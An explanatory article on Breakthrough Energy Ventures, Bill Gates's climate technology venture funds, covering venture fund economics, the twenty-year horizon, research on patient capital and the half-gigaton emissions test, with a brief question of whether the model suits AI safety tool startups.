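# Breakthrough Energy Ventures: twenty-year venture capital for climate technology, and whether it suits AI safety tools

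## How venture funds work and why Breakthrough Energy Ventures was founded

Breakthrough Energy Ventures (BEV) is a group of venture capital funds that invest in young companies whose technology could cut greenhouse gas emissions. Bill Gates launched it in December 2016 with about $1 billion from very rich investors. It is part of Breakthrough Energy, the umbrella organisation for his clean energy work. The investors accepted a twenty-year horizon, about twice the usual length, and the managers consider only technologies that could cut emissions by 500 million tonnes a year, roughly 1% of the world total. By 2026 BEV had invested in more than 130 companies, including developers of fusion reactors, geothermal power and long-lasting batteries, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update 2026*.

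Funders of AI safety tools (products for testing, understanding, monitoring, securing or insuring AI systems) may face some of the difficulties that led Gates to this design, since demand is uncertain and the payoffs may be distant. Whether the design would suit these tools depends on how it works, which is easiest to see by comparing it with an ordinary venture fund.

### An ordinary venture fund

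A venture fund is a partnership with an end date. Outside investors, called limited partners, promise it money but do not choose its investments. The managers, called general partners, pick the companies, buy shares in them and later sell the shares. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) describes a typical fund as lasting ten years. The managers buy into ten to twenty startups during the first five years and collect the proceeds during the last five. A startup raises money in rounds, beginning with a "seed" round of $1 million or less. Rounds A, B and so on typically raise about $10 million each, and late growth rounds can reach $100 million or more.

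The fund gets its money back through an exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock market. If no exit comes within three to five years of a big funding round, the managers will probably give up on the company and stop investing in it. The fund then records a write-down, which lowers the value of the holding in its accounts, or a write-off, which lowers it to zero.

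Managers typically charge a yearly fee of 2% of the money promised, which may shrink towards the end of the fund, and keep 20% of the profit once the limited partners have their capital back. In a $100 million fund, ten years of fees at the full rate take $20 million, leaving $80 million for companies, say $5 million for each of sixteen. Suppose twelve of them return nothing and three return exactly what the fund put in. The sixteenth must then return $85 million, or 17 times its cost, for the limited partners to break even. For them to double their money after the managers take their share of the profit, it must return $210 million, or 42 times its cost. Managers expect most of their companies to fail, so they look for startups that could quickly pay back ten to a hundred times the investment.

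The "quickly" comes from the way investors measure success. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the yearly rate that makes an investment's cash flows and remaining value sum to zero in present value. With one payment in and one payment out after t years, it is

IRR = (money out ÷ money in)^(1/t) − 1.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in a startup and owns 12% of the company when a buyer acquires it for $200 million. The fund receives $24 million, or 2.4 times its money. Its internal rate of return (IRR) is 19% a year if the sale comes after five years, but 9% if it comes after ten.

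Two simpler ratios, DPI and TVPI, don't account for time. DPI ("distributions to paid-in") is the cash investors have received divided by the cash they have paid in. TVPI ("total value to paid-in") adds the estimated value of the fund's remaining holdings to the cash received before dividing. If investors have paid in $80 million and received $20 million, and the managers value the remaining shares at $100 million, DPI is 0.25 and TVPI is 1.5. The managers' estimate accounts for 1.25 of that 1.5. A write-down of the remaining shares lowers TVPI but not DPI, which counts only cash already distributed.

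### The first clean technology boom

From about 2005, Silicon Valley tried to fund clean energy this way. The case looked good at the time because US petrol prices had roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008, Congress had passed tax credits for wind and solar power, and several solar companies had gone public at high valuations. John Doerr, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, said in a 2007 TED talk that going green was "bigger than the Internet". First-round investment rose from $123 million for 16 new companies in 2006 to nearly $1 billion for more than 100 in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust, a clean energy investor where Gaddy worked.

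Then several things went wrong at once. Shale drilling lowered the price of natural gas, Chinese factories flooded the market with cheap solar panels, and the financial crisis made credit scarce. Solyndra, a maker of cylindrical solar tubes, went bankrupt despite $500 million in federal loan guarantees, and its failure became an issue in the 2012 presidential election. Venture firms had put more than $25 billion into the sector between 2006 and 2011, and they lost over half of it. After 2009 they backed barely 25 new companies a year.

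Gaddy and colleagues investigated whether this was bad luck or whether venture funds were the wrong kind of investor. They collected public records of A rounds from 2006 to 2011 in clean technology, software and medicine, and followed the companies to the end of 2014. More than 90% of the clean technology companies funded after 2007 failed to return even the original investment. Venture investors expect 80% to 90% of early investments to fail, so the bigger problem was that too few of the surviving companies returned enough to cover the losses.

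Returns also varied widely by type of company. Clean technology software returned about three and a half times the money invested. Companies with new materials, chemicals or processes returned a sixth of it, and companies that combined existing hardware in new ways returned a twentieth. Gaddy and colleagues take this spread as evidence that most of the failures had little to do with the economy. But cheap gas and cheap solar panels probably hurt makers of solar cells and biofuels more than makers of thermostat software, so the spread does not fully separate bad luck from a poor fit with venture capital.

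They give four reasons why clean technology suits venture capital badly. New science takes longer to work out than the three to five years venture investors like to wait. Factories cost hundreds of millions of dollars, often while the technology is still changing. The products compete with commodities such as oil and silicon panels, where thin margins leave little for research. And utilities and industrial companies, the natural buyers of these startups, seldom buy risky ones or pay much for future growth. Medical startups are also slow and expensive, so this last reason has to explain why they did better. Drug companies often buy a startup before regulators have approved its product, which lets early investors sell their stakes. But the measured gap is small, with 6% of medical startups finding a buyer on good terms and just under 4% of clean technology startups doing so.

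The method has a bias that matters for a patient fund. About 90% of the companies in the data had neither closed nor reached an exit, and Gaddy and colleagues counted any company that had raised nothing for three years as worth zero. They applied the rule to all three sectors, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but some of the companies counted as worthless might have made money for an investor who could wait longer. Individual companies also affect the averages a lot. Including Nest, the thermostat maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion, raises the IRR for clean technology companies funded in 2010 from minus 23% to 45%. Tesla falls outside the period, and its first-round investors of 2004 held shares worth about 26 times their cost when it listed in 2010.

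Gaddy and colleagues called for clean energy to be funded from different sources: corporations willing to buy startups, governments willing to share the cost of research and demonstration plants, and "patient capital", whose owners accept a much longer wait than ten years. They named Gates and his fellow billionaires as a likely source of patient capital. They did not conclude that investors should leave clean energy alone or stick to software.

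### From the Paris coalition to a fund

Gates had announced that group, the Breakthrough Energy Coalition, at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in November 2015. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, its 28 investors came from ten countries and pledged to invest early, broadly and boldly in new energy technology. At the same conference, twenty countries launched Mission Innovation, promising to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years. The two pledges were meant to support each other. E&E News' *The new clean-tech billionaires' club* described the private money, which one member estimated at $2 billion over five years, as a lure for governments to pay for more basic research. The investors would then turn the results into companies.

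In a statement quoted in Xconomy's *Gates Leads Global Billionaires in Clean Energy Investment Pledge*, the coalition conceded that early investment in new energy systems was "unlikely to meet the market tests of traditional angel or VC investors" until the economics of energy changed. So the founders thought ordinary venture firms were right, by their own criteria, to stay away, and that investors with different criteria should step in.

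Working out those terms took a year. The coalition announced BEV on 12 December 2016, with a commitment of more than $1 billion and a twenty-year horizon, according to Mission Innovation (2016). *Bill Gates Is Heading a $1 Billion Clean Energy Venture Fund* (Korosec, 2016) gave the figure as "up to $1 billion". About twenty people joined Gates, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Michael Bloomberg. RESET's *Bill Gates and Co-Investors Pledge Over $1 Billion to Fight Climate Change* noted that some coalition members preferred to invest on their own. Press accounts have often confused the coalition's members with BEV's investors. Mark Zuckerberg and George Soros, for instance, belonged to the Paris coalition but are not on Breakthrough Energy's published list of BEV investors.

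Gates chaired the first board. Martin (2016), in *Bill Gates joins other billionaires for climate change fund*, lists the other directors:

- Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba
- Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries
- John Arnold, a former hedge fund manager
- Hasso Plattner, co-founder of the software company SAP
- John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins
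- Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures

The investors were together worth about $170 billion, so the whole fund amounted to about 0.6% of their wealth, and they could afford to wait for returns or lose the money. By March 2023, Abigail Johnson of the fund manager Fidelity had joined the board, and Ma and Plattner had left it but remained investors, according to *Breakthrough Energy Ventures*, a slide presentation by one of the firm's managing directors (Cabot, 2023).

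Doerr's and Khosla's firms had been among the leading investors in the first boom. At the launch, Doerr, one of the directors, told Fortune (2016) that there was "not enough patient risk-welcoming capital" for energy. He hoped that early breakthroughs would bring in larger funds and sovereign wealth funds to pay for growth, the expensive stage, once the risk had gone.

Gates had a different worry. He told MIT Technology Review that one of the biggest problems was finding enough companies doing the right kind of work, and added, "I wish just writing a bigger check was the solution." BEV made its first investment in December 2017, a year after the launch. The delay is consistent with his worry, though a new firm also needs time to hire people.

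### The later funds and what their sizes mean

BEV has since raised more money in several separate funds. The sizes and dates below come mainly from Utility Dive (2024) and New Private Markets.

| Fund | Date | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEV I | 2016 | $1 billion | Mainly early-stage companies |
| BEV Europe | 2019 | €100 million, half of it from the European Investment Bank | European startups |
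| BEV II | 2021 | $1.25 billion | Same strategy as BEV I |
| Select Fund I | January 2023 | Not announced at launch | Larger sums for late-stage companies |
| BEV III | Launched July 2023 | $839 million raised by July 2024 | Similar to BEV I and II |

Select departs most from the original plan. It mainly helps existing portfolio companies build demonstration projects. Temasek, a state-owned investor from Singapore, put money into it, according to The Edge Singapore's *Temasek to invest in new fund under Bill Gates-backed Breakthrough Energy Ventures*. Besides the venture funds, Breakthrough Energy has run a Fellows programme for earlier-stage inventors, a policy operation, and Catalyst, a fund for first commercial-scale plants. Catalyst had stopped making new investments by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Gates' Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers*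 (2026).

Investors have returned to climate technology since BEV was founded. Rodi Guidero, who heads the firm, told an interviewer from the consultancy BCG (2026) that it had started "out of the ashes of Cleantech", when investors had given up on the field. Venture investment in climate technology reached $42.2 billion in 2025, still 28.5% below its 2021 level, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Climate Tech VC Trends*. Guidero now sees a shortage of funding at a later stage, when a company has working technology and needs the kind of money that builds infrastructure. BEV's own backers have grown from 20 investors to more than 75, some of them institutions.

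BEV's published totals differ mostly because they were published at different times. Cabot's slides of March 2023 give over $2 billion in three funds, while a Breakthrough Energy web page gives more than $3.5 billion. BEV I, BEV II and BEV Europe add up to roughly $2.35 billion, and the later $839 million for BEV III brings the sum to about $3.2 billion. Select presumably accounts for much of the rest.

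Both totals are for committed capital, which is money that limited partners have promised. A venture fund's managers collect it over several years as they find companies to invest in. They hold some back for later rounds and usually take their fees out of it. A young fund can therefore have invested very little of its committed capital. In June 2018, a year and a half after the launch, Fortune (2018) reported two early deals: $6.4 million for Quidnet Energy, which stores energy by pumping water into underground rock, and $9 million for the battery company Form Energy. Together the deals came to about 1.5% of the $1 billion, and other investors had supplied part of the money for them.

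The same distinction applies to a figure that BEV often quotes. Guidero wrote to investors in 2026 that BEV's companies had raised about ten dollars for every dollar BEV invested. He did not say in the letter how much BEV had invested by then, and multiplying the $3.5 billion of commitments by ten would overstate what the companies have raised.

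## How a twenty-year horizon changes a fund's decisions

BEV's twenty years could be a legal deadline in the partnership agreement for the managers to sell everything and return the money, or a looser statement of how long everyone expects to wait. Only a legal deadline protects the managers from investors who lose patience after ten years.

John Doerr, whose firm helped design the first fund, told Fortune in December 2016 that it was "a 20-year fund", whereas ordinary venture funds "have a four-year active life and a 10-year life to the partnership". The comparison suggests that he meant the partnership's legal duration. Later descriptions are less specific. When BEV raised its second fund in January 2021, ImpactAlpha's *Breakthrough Energy Ventures doubles down on cleantech* mentioned a twenty-year "investment timeframe", and in 2023 Cabot listed a "20-year investment horizon" as a feature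 of the whole firm.

There is less evidence about the third fund. A spokesperson told the technology news site GeekWire that its investment focus would be similar to that of the first two, referring to sectors. New Private Markets could not establish whether the fund keeps the original approach to risk and return. The fund's *Form D/A* (2024), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists it as a Delaware limited partnership, but the form has no field for how long a fund will last. Guidero promised a long horizon in a 2026 letter to investors, published by Breakthrough Energy, but didn't give a number.

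Twenty years was probably the legal term of BEV's first fund, and it was the stated horizon when BEV raised the second. It is unknown whether BEV III or Select has the same legal term, because venture firms rarely publish their partnership agreements.

### The price of waiting

A longer wait for the same gain sharply lowers an investment's annual rate of return (IRR). A tenfold gain earns about 33% a year over 8 years but only about 14% over 18. To earn 33% a year over 18 years, the investment would have to return 178 times its cost. The table shows the multiple of its cost that an investment must return, before fees, to earn various annual rates.

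| Yearly return wanted | Sale after 8 years | Sale after 12 years | Sale after 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 8.9 | 27 |
| 30% | 8.2 | 23 | 112 |

A fund that waits this long therefore needs companies that become enormous, or investors who will accept a lower yearly rate of return. Gates wrote in 2016 that BEV's investors would wait longer for returns than other funds' investors, but that doesn't specify a rate. Ten years later, Guidero promised "venture-scale returns" in a letter. If that means 20% a year, a stake held for 18 years has to return 27 times its cost.

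A twenty-year horizon lets managers hold a stake for longer, but they can still sell in year 5 if someone offers a good price. Suppose a buyer offers ten times cost in year 8 and the fund's investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere. Holding until year 18 makes sense only if the managers expect the stake to be worth at least 26 times its cost by then. A fund that ignores this calculation and holds its winners out of habit will cost its investors money.

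Total fees also grow with the length of the fund. A flat yearly fee of 2% takes 20% of commitments over ten years and 40% over twenty. A $1 billion fund would have $800 million to invest if it ran for ten years and $600 million if it ran for twenty. For the limited partners to double their money after the managers take 20% of the profit, the fund has to collect $2.25 billion. That is 2.8 times the money invested for the ten-year fund and 3.75 times for the twenty-year one.

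This is the worst case. An annual fee of 2% for ten years and 1% for the next ten would take 30% of the fund. BEV has not published its fees, so outsiders can't tell how much of the first billion dollars will reach companies.

A slow company also tends to need more rounds of funding, and each round creates new shares that shrink the early investors' stakes. If a fund owns 15% of a company after the Series A round, and the buyers in each later round end up with 20% of the company, the fund's stake falls to 7.7% after three later rounds and 3.9% after six. If an acquirer then pays $1 billion, the fund collects $77 million after three rounds or $39 million after six.

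A diluted stake can still gain value, because the new money should make the company more valuable. Half the stake in a company worth three times as much is worth 50% more. But the early fund can keep its 15% only by buying 15% of every new round. If the six rounds raise $1 billion in total, as they might for a company that builds factories, that costs $150 million, or 15% of BEV's first fund.

### Which companies a fund can back

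A longer fund life most directly affects which companies a fund can back, and when. If a company needs seven years from first investment to exit, a ten-year fund can back it only in the fund's first three years, while a twenty-year fund can do so for thirteen. If the company needs twelve years, the ten-year fund can't back it without counting on an extension.

Breakthrough Energy made roughly this case in 2023. Microsoft took 26 months from hiring its first Windows programmer to shipping Windows 1.0, but a fusion plant or carbon-free steelworks can take decades to get from the laboratory to the market. These technologies also lack standard checkpoints like the clinical trials in drug development, so investors often can't tell how well a company will do until its product is on sale.

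The best evidence that a fund's lifespan affects what its managers buy is Barrot's *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (2017). The study, described in full in his 2014 working paper, covers 3,435 North American venture funds raised between 1980 and 2010 and their first investments in 19,607 companies. Nearly all these funds had ten-year lives, so Barrot could tell from a fund's age how much time it had left and compare the same fund's choices at different ages.

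Funds more than three years old picked companies that were on average 3.5 years older than those picked by younger funds. The gap narrows but remains when Barrot controls for differences between funds and periods. In its fourth year, a fund chose companies 8 to 16% older than those it chose in its first. Companies backed by funds with more time left also increased their patenting faster, by 17 to 25% for a similar difference in fund age.

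Other things change as a fund ages. For example, its managers become busier and start thinking about raising the next fund. Barrot therefore ran the same test on corporate venture funds and on evergreen funds, which have no fixed end date, and found no shift towards older companies, so the deadline is the likely cause of that shift in ordinary funds. The patent result is harder to interpret, because younger companies may be at the stage when companies accumulate patents.

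None of this evidence measures the effect of a twenty-year fund. Barrot compares funds with, say, nine years left to funds with six. Extending a fund from ten years to twenty helps only the companies that need more than ten. If a company that makes software for monitoring AI systems will either find customers or run out of money within five years, it gains almost nothing from the second decade.

Josh Lerner, a professor at Harvard Business School, drew on research of this kind when he told an investors' symposium that venture funds must "break the tyranny" of the ten-year cycle, according to *Long-term investors can help break VC's short-term trap* (2025). In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Lerner and Ramana Nanda argued that only a narrow band of technologies meets venture investors' requirements. They also worried that venture firms had relaxed their oversight of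 companies. Longer funds would not fix that problem and might make it worse.

### How much to hold back

Managers have to decide how much money to keep for later rounds in companies they have already backed. BEV planned to spread its second fund, then about $1 billion, over up to 50 startups, according to ImpactAlpha. With 50 startups, that is around $20 million each before fees, including both first investments and later rounds. Antora Energy, a BEV company that stores heat for factories, had raised $50 million in total by the end of its A round. Even a large fund can't finance many such companies through to full production, however long the fund lasts.

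Startups tend to do better when a venture fund invests in them early in the fund's life. In *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues (2025) studied 1,043 seed investments in Israeli startups, each with a single venture fund as the investor. For each year older a fund was when it invested, the startup received 27% fewer later investments from that fund, and the startup's chance of an exit fell by up to 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 23.5%. Extra time with the fund helped most in industries that need a lot of capital, which is encouraging for BEV.

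Barrot found the opposite for exits, with older funds slightly more likely to sell a company successfully. The two results are compatible because older funds choose more mature companies, which are closer to a sale, while Haran Rosen and colleagues looked only at seed investments. They also found that experienced founders tend to choose younger funds, so some of younger funds' advantage comes from better founders, and extending a fund's life would not increase the number of such founders.

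Using four decades of US patents, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) found in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* that during recessions venture investors save money for struggling companies they already own and turn to less innovative firms that are closer to profit. A twenty-year fund has more time to recover from a recession, but it is also likely to go through more of them, and its reserves have to last longer.

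BEV solved the shortage of reserves, without tying up the first fund's money for years, by creating the Select fund. Select is meant to invest in 15 to 20 companies whose technology works and has found a market, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Patient Capital ≠ Lazy Capital* (2024). There is a conflict of interest when Select invests in companies that an earlier BEV fund already owns, because BEV manages both funds and a higher price improves the earlier fund's accounts at Select's expense.

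### Sales at the deadline and second attempts

When an ordinary fund reaches its tenth year, its managers have to decide what to do with whatever they still own, though they can usually ask for a little more time. The 24 fund prospectuses Barrot read allowed an average of two one-year extensions, and most required a majority of the limited partners to agree. After that, the investors typically cut the management fee or stop paying it while the managers sell what is left. Barrot also cites work by Masulis and Nahata showing that funds sell companies for less as they near their end.

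*VC funds: Aging brings Myopia* (Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show that a fund's deadline distorts decisions well before it arrives. In the model, the manager learns halfway through a project whether it is good and whether it is likely to run late, but the limited partners and outside buyers do not. When the fund closes, the manager must sell any unfinished project at a price that reflects the average quality of all unfinished projects.

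In a made-up example, a fund nearing its end holds ten companies. Three are good and will each be worth $100 million once they finish, and the other seven are worthless. Two of the good ones finish in time. Buyers know that one of the eight unfinished companies is good, but not which one, so they offer $12.5 million for each. The manager therefore gains more by keeping a worthless company going until the deadline and selling it for $12.5 million than by dropping it early to free money for a safe project worth $5 million. The slow but good company also sells for only $12.5 million, an eighth of its value, so the manager may stop spending time on it, and without that help it fails.

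The 2005 version of the paper estimates the loss at 10 to 25% of the value the fund could have created. That estimate is not very reliable, because the worked example uses 10% both as the share of projects that are good and as the share that are bad. The mechanism doesn't depend on the estimate, though. A longer fund life should reduce the loss because more of the slow companies can finish developing before the fund has to sell them.

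A twenty-year horizon also leaves time for a second attempt. A company's pilot plant might fail in year 7 of the fund. The founders believe a redesigned plant would take three years to build, and the company would need four more to reach a sale. The exit would then come in year 14, too late for a ten-year fund even with a generous extension. Its managers would be right to stop funding the company, however good the new design.

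A twenty-year fund has time to support a second attempt after a company's first one fails, but that may not be enough if the company also depends on less patient investors. BEV's companies get most of their money from other investors, many of which have ten-year funds. If these investors give up after the first failure, BEV must either pay for the second attempt almost alone or let the company close.

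### Do patient investors make patient managers?

A fund's patience depends on its formal life and perhaps also on its investors. Li, Liu and Xu (2026), in *The Impact of Patient Capital*, used a Chinese reform to separate the two. In 2014 the government allowed insurers, which seldom sell their fund stakes early, to invest in venture funds that raise money in renminbi. The reform did not affect funds that raise dollars, mostly from foreigners. Many Chinese venture firms run both kinds, so the researchers could compare renminbi and dollar funds under the same managers.

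After the reform, the renminbi funds backed companies that were 1.2 years younger and held them about nine months longer. The rate at which their companies were sold or listed on a stock market rose by 55% relative to the dollar funds, and the number of patents rose by 69%. In a separate experiment with hypothetical investors, 116 fund managers chose longer fund lives when more of the money came from patient investors.

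These effects are large given that insurers' share of the money in renminbi funds rose by only 3 percentage points. Li and colleagues label the paper preliminary, and they had no data on the funds' returns. Something else that favoured renminbi funds after 2014 may have added to the effect, although the results held up in several checks for this.

The Chinese managers ranked rich individuals and family offices as the least patient investors, and the rich individuals did sell their fund stakes early most often. BEV raised its first fund from rich individuals. Gates and his co-investors are far richer than most of those in the Chinese data and joined for a cause, so the finding may not apply to them. But it suggests that BEV's backers are patient by personal choice and could change their minds. The later funds also have institutional investors, whose staff may have to justify slow returns to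 a committee.

### Other ways to be patient

An evergreen fund, also called an open-ended fund, is another way to give companies time. It has no end date and reinvests the proceeds when it sells its stakes. Barrot's results suggest that its managers don't shift towards safer companies as the fund ages. But its investors have no set date for getting their money back. If the fund lets them withdraw, it needs cash to pay them and must value companies that nobody has tried to sell.

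The Engine, a venture firm that came out of MIT, is closer to BEV in design. It backs companies working on difficult science and engineering, and ImpactAlpha described its horizon as similarly long. It has often invested alongside BEV, which eases the problem of impatient co-investors.

When a fund nears its end, its managers can move one or more of its companies into a new one, called a continuation fund. The old investors choose between cash and a share of the new fund. This gives more time to the few companies that deserve it, without committing everyone to twenty years at the start. But the managers have a conflict of interest over the price, because they act for both the seller and the buyer and know more than either group of investors. Kandel and colleagues note that partnership agreements often restrict sales to a firm's later funds for this reason.

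Under one proposed remedy, the manager would lose control of unfinished companies at the deadline but keep a claim on the cash they eventually produce. The manager would then have a reason to help a good company that is slow to develop, and would earn nothing from a worthless one. This would fix the incentives without lengthening the fund, though someone would still have to finance the companies after the deadline.

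Ordinary venture funds have also been getting longer, though not by design. Loizos (2025), in *'Our funds are 20 years old'*, reported that they now last nearly twice as long as they used to, with billions of dollars stuck in startups that may never justify their 2021 valuations. BEV's twenty years therefore look less unusual than they did in 2016. But a fund that reaches twenty years by accident gets few of the benefits of one planned that way, because its managers chose companies to suit a ten-year fund and have probably spent their reserves, and its investors expected their money back long ago.

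### Does patience protect weak companies?

The main objection to patient capital is that it lets managers delay admitting failure. Writing off a company means reporting a loss, perhaps just before raising the next fund, so a manager may prefer to wait and hope the company recovers. Kandel and colleagues point out that most limited partners are institutions that don't need their money back after ten years. These investors insist on the limit because they can't see for themselves how the companies are doing, and a fixed date forces managers to show results. On this view, BEV's investors gave up one of their few controls.

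Breakthrough Energy says it is patient with climate companies because they have few checkpoints before a product reaches the market. The lack of checkpoints also makes it harder for a fund to tell a slow company from one that will never work.

Breakthrough Energy's *Patient Capital ≠ Lazy Capital* argues that a good investor helps solve a company's problems and doesn't just attend board meetings. Its main example is a technical report of more than 100 pages on the economics of fusion, which BEV wrote and shared with other investors. Nearly a dozen major investors said the report had been transformative in their decision to invest in the field. At Antora, one BEV employee joined the board and another attended as an observer, and BEV introduced the company to customers and suppliers of renewable power. Antora switched on its first commercial-scale unit two years after BEV invested, so BEV's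 help may have mattered more than its twenty-year horizon.

Independent evidence supports part of this. Among the Israeli startups, extra years with a fund improved the chance of an exit more when the fund specialised in the company's field, which Haran Rosen and colleagues take as a sign that the investors' guidance was useful. BEV is a specialist, and according to Cabot, over half its staff had a doctorate or had run a startup. But in March 2023 it had 32 staff for more than 100 companies, or about three companies per person even counting staff who don't work with companies, so it can't have worked closely with all of them.

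The reply also doesn't quite address the objection, which is about when BEV stops funding its companies, not how hard it works for them. An investor devoted to its companies may find it harder to stop funding them than a less diligent investor would. The Chinese study offers some reassurance, since exits rose along with patience, but it looked at an extra nine months, which is far less than an extra ten years.

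A fund with a long horizon can still be strict if it treats each funding round as a new decision. The managers can set a technical goal and a budget, and stop investing if the company misses the goal without learning anything that changes its prospects. A company's failure to attract new outside investors is also a warning, though in a boom year like 2021 even weak companies could raise money. BEV hasn't published the goals it sets or how often it has refused companies further funding, so outsiders have to judge its strictness by results.

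In slides from 2023, Cabot cited the usual rule that 20% of investments "make the fund" and said that BEV had so far seen "the inverse", apparently meaning that most of its companies were doing well. BEV had made its first investment little more than five years earlier, so the low failure rate could mean either that it had chosen unusually well or that it had not yet admitted its mistakes.

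## Choosing companies by the emissions they could cut

BEV's long horizon lets it wait for slow companies, and its managers use two main tests to decide which ones are worth the wait. First, a company's technology must be able to cut greenhouse gas emissions by half a gigaton (500 million tonnes) a year at full scale. Second, customers must eventually choose the product for its price and performance, whether or not they care about the climate. A Breakthrough Energy web page also lists two vaguer criteria, that companies should attract other investors and fill gaps in climate technology.

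### The half-gigaton test

Breakthrough Energy explained in 2023 that, because little time is left to deal with climate change, a company that can only ever cut emissions a little isn't worth funding, even if its technology is certain to work. BEV therefore asks for a "conceivable pathway" to cutting emissions by 500 million tonnes a year.

BEV's managers look for such companies in five sectors, which they call the Grand Challenges. In the table, the emissions of each sector come from Breakthrough Energy's *The State of the Transition 2024* (2024), and the number of companies comes from *Empowering innovators to build the future of energy* on its website.

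| Sector | Yearly emissions (gigatons) | Share of world total | Half a gigaton as a share of the sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15.3 | 30% | 3.3% | 29 |
| Electricity | 14.4 | 28% | 3.5% | 26 |
| Agriculture | 9.9 | 19% | 5.1% | 20 |
| Transport | 8.0 | 16% | 6.3% | 17 |
| Buildings | 3.7 | 7% | 14% | 11 |

Each sector's share of the portfolio is close to its share of emissions. Manufacturing, for example, has 28% of the companies and 30% of the emissions. But the emissions shares depend partly on how sectors are defined. Buildings account for 7% of emissions by this count, but about 40% if the count includes construction materials and the energy for heating and cooling. So a company that makes better windows could cut emissions by half a gigaton much more easily than the last row suggests.

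Eric Toone, a former chemistry professor at Duke University, oversees the evaluation of technologies as Breakthrough Energy's chief technical officer. He is also the technical lead on BEV's investment committee.

Jonah Goldman, a managing director at Breakthrough Energy, told Leaf (2021), in *Inside the ambitious venture Bill Gates built to beat climate change*, that the threshold applies to an invention once it is deployed. So BEV asks how much a technology would cut emissions if it succeeded, and doesn't forecast that it will. According to Breakthrough Energy's *Ambition in Action* (2024), each of BEV's more than 110 companies has the potential to meet this threshold. Their potential cuts add up to at least 55 gigatons a year, more than the 52 gigatons the whole world emits.

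The sum is impossible because many of the companies are competing to remove the same emissions. BEV has backed five fusion companies and several makers of low-carbon cement, and if one company wins most of its market, its competitors can't. Each company's potential may be realistic by itself, but adding the figures up doesn't give the potential of the portfolio.

It is also unclear whether the half gigaton refers to cuts by one company or by everyone using its technology. Breakthrough Energy has attributed it to technologies on its web page and to each company in *Ambition in Action*. *GHG Impact Methodology 2024* (2025), from another climate investor, Climate Investment, uses "potential" for a whole class of technology, such as electric cars, and "planned impact" for one maker, such as BYD. The target is much harder to meet if it applies to a single company, although a company can spread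 its technology by licensing it to others, as BEV's steel company Boston Metal plans to do.

### A worked example: cement

The estimate is a product of three numbers:

yearly cut = yearly output of the market × emissions avoided per unit × share of the market won

The world makes roughly 4 billion tonnes of cement a year, and each tonne emits roughly 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), for a total of about 2.4 gigatons a year. That is consistent with Breakthrough Energy's estimate that cement and steel together cause 10% of world emissions, or about 5.2 gigatons. A cement that emits nothing would have to win about 21% of the world market (0.5 ÷ 2.4) to cut 0.5 gigatons a year and pass the test.

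A cement that removes only part of the emissions needs a bigger share. Breakthrough Energy reports that concrete made with a new cement from Ecocem, a BEV company, emits 70% less than concrete made with the average European blend. CarbonCure, another BEV company, injects captured CO2 into fresh concrete, which lowers emissions by 10 to 30%, according to Leaf. The two figures use different baselines, so the shares below are approximate.

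| Cut in emissions per tonne | Share of the world market needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 10% | More than the whole market |

CarbonCure would pass BEV's test only if it performed at the top of its range and treated more than two-thirds of the world's concrete. Leaf noted that CarbonCure's method falls well short of eliminating emissions and suggested combining it with others. BEV may have counted those combinations, or later improvements, when it judged the company's potential.

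The result also depends on the product chosen for comparison. Brimstone, a third BEV company, plans a demonstration plant that would make 140,000 tonnes of cement and avoid more than 120,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. That is about 0.86 tonnes avoided per tonne of cement, well above the 0.6 used here. The difference is probably because Brimstone compares its product with pure Portland cement, while much of the world's cement contains slag, ash or limestone, which lowers average emissions per tonne. With Brimstone's figure, the share needed falls from 21% to 15%. Avoiding half a gigaton a year would take about 4,200 plants of that size.

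The first two numbers in the product can be checked, but the market share is mostly a guess. In a sector as big as manufacturing, a company can pass by assuming a modest share. The test is therefore good at ruling out technologies for small markets, but is little help in choosing the best of the remaining companies.

### What the estimate leaves out

The half-gigaton test does not account for the company's chance of success, when the cuts would begin, what would have happened without the investment, or how much credit each investor deserves.

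These omissions can reverse a decision. Suppose a fund can back one of two companies. The first has a 2% chance of cutting 2 gigatons a year from 2045. The second has a 40% chance of cutting 0.3 gigatons a year from 2032. Only the first passes BEV's test, but its expected cut by 2050 is 0.2 gigatons (2 × 2% × 5 years), compared with about 2.2 gigatons for the second (0.3 × 40% × 18 years).

If the second company has a 90% chance of raising the same money elsewhere, the fund's own contribution drops to about 0.22 gigatons. That is roughly what it would contribute by funding the first company if nobody else would. BEV's preference for huge, unlikely projects is therefore easiest to defend when other investors won't fund them.

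Climate investors have built more detailed methods. One of the best known is CRANE (Carbon Reduction Assessment for New Enterprises), a free online tool that the non-profit investor Prime Coalition launched in 2020 and that is now part of the software platform Koi. BEV was in the user group that advised on its design, according to GlobeNewswire's *CRANE Software Project Launches to Address Gap in Climate Impact Assessment Solutions* (2019), and ImpactAlpha later named BEV among the tool's 500 users. This doesn't establish that BEV relies on CRANE for its own half-gigaton decisions.

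CRANE multiplies the emissions avoided per unit by the number of units, as in the cement example. Koi's *CRANE Tier* (2026) describes two versions of the estimate. "Potential impact" starts from the size of the market and assumes the technology spreads along a standard S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. "Planned impact" starts from one company's own sales forecasts. CRANE follows guidance from Project Frame, a group of climate investors that Prime Coalition also convenes. Project Frame adds a third version, "realised impact", which uses actual sales and measured emissions.

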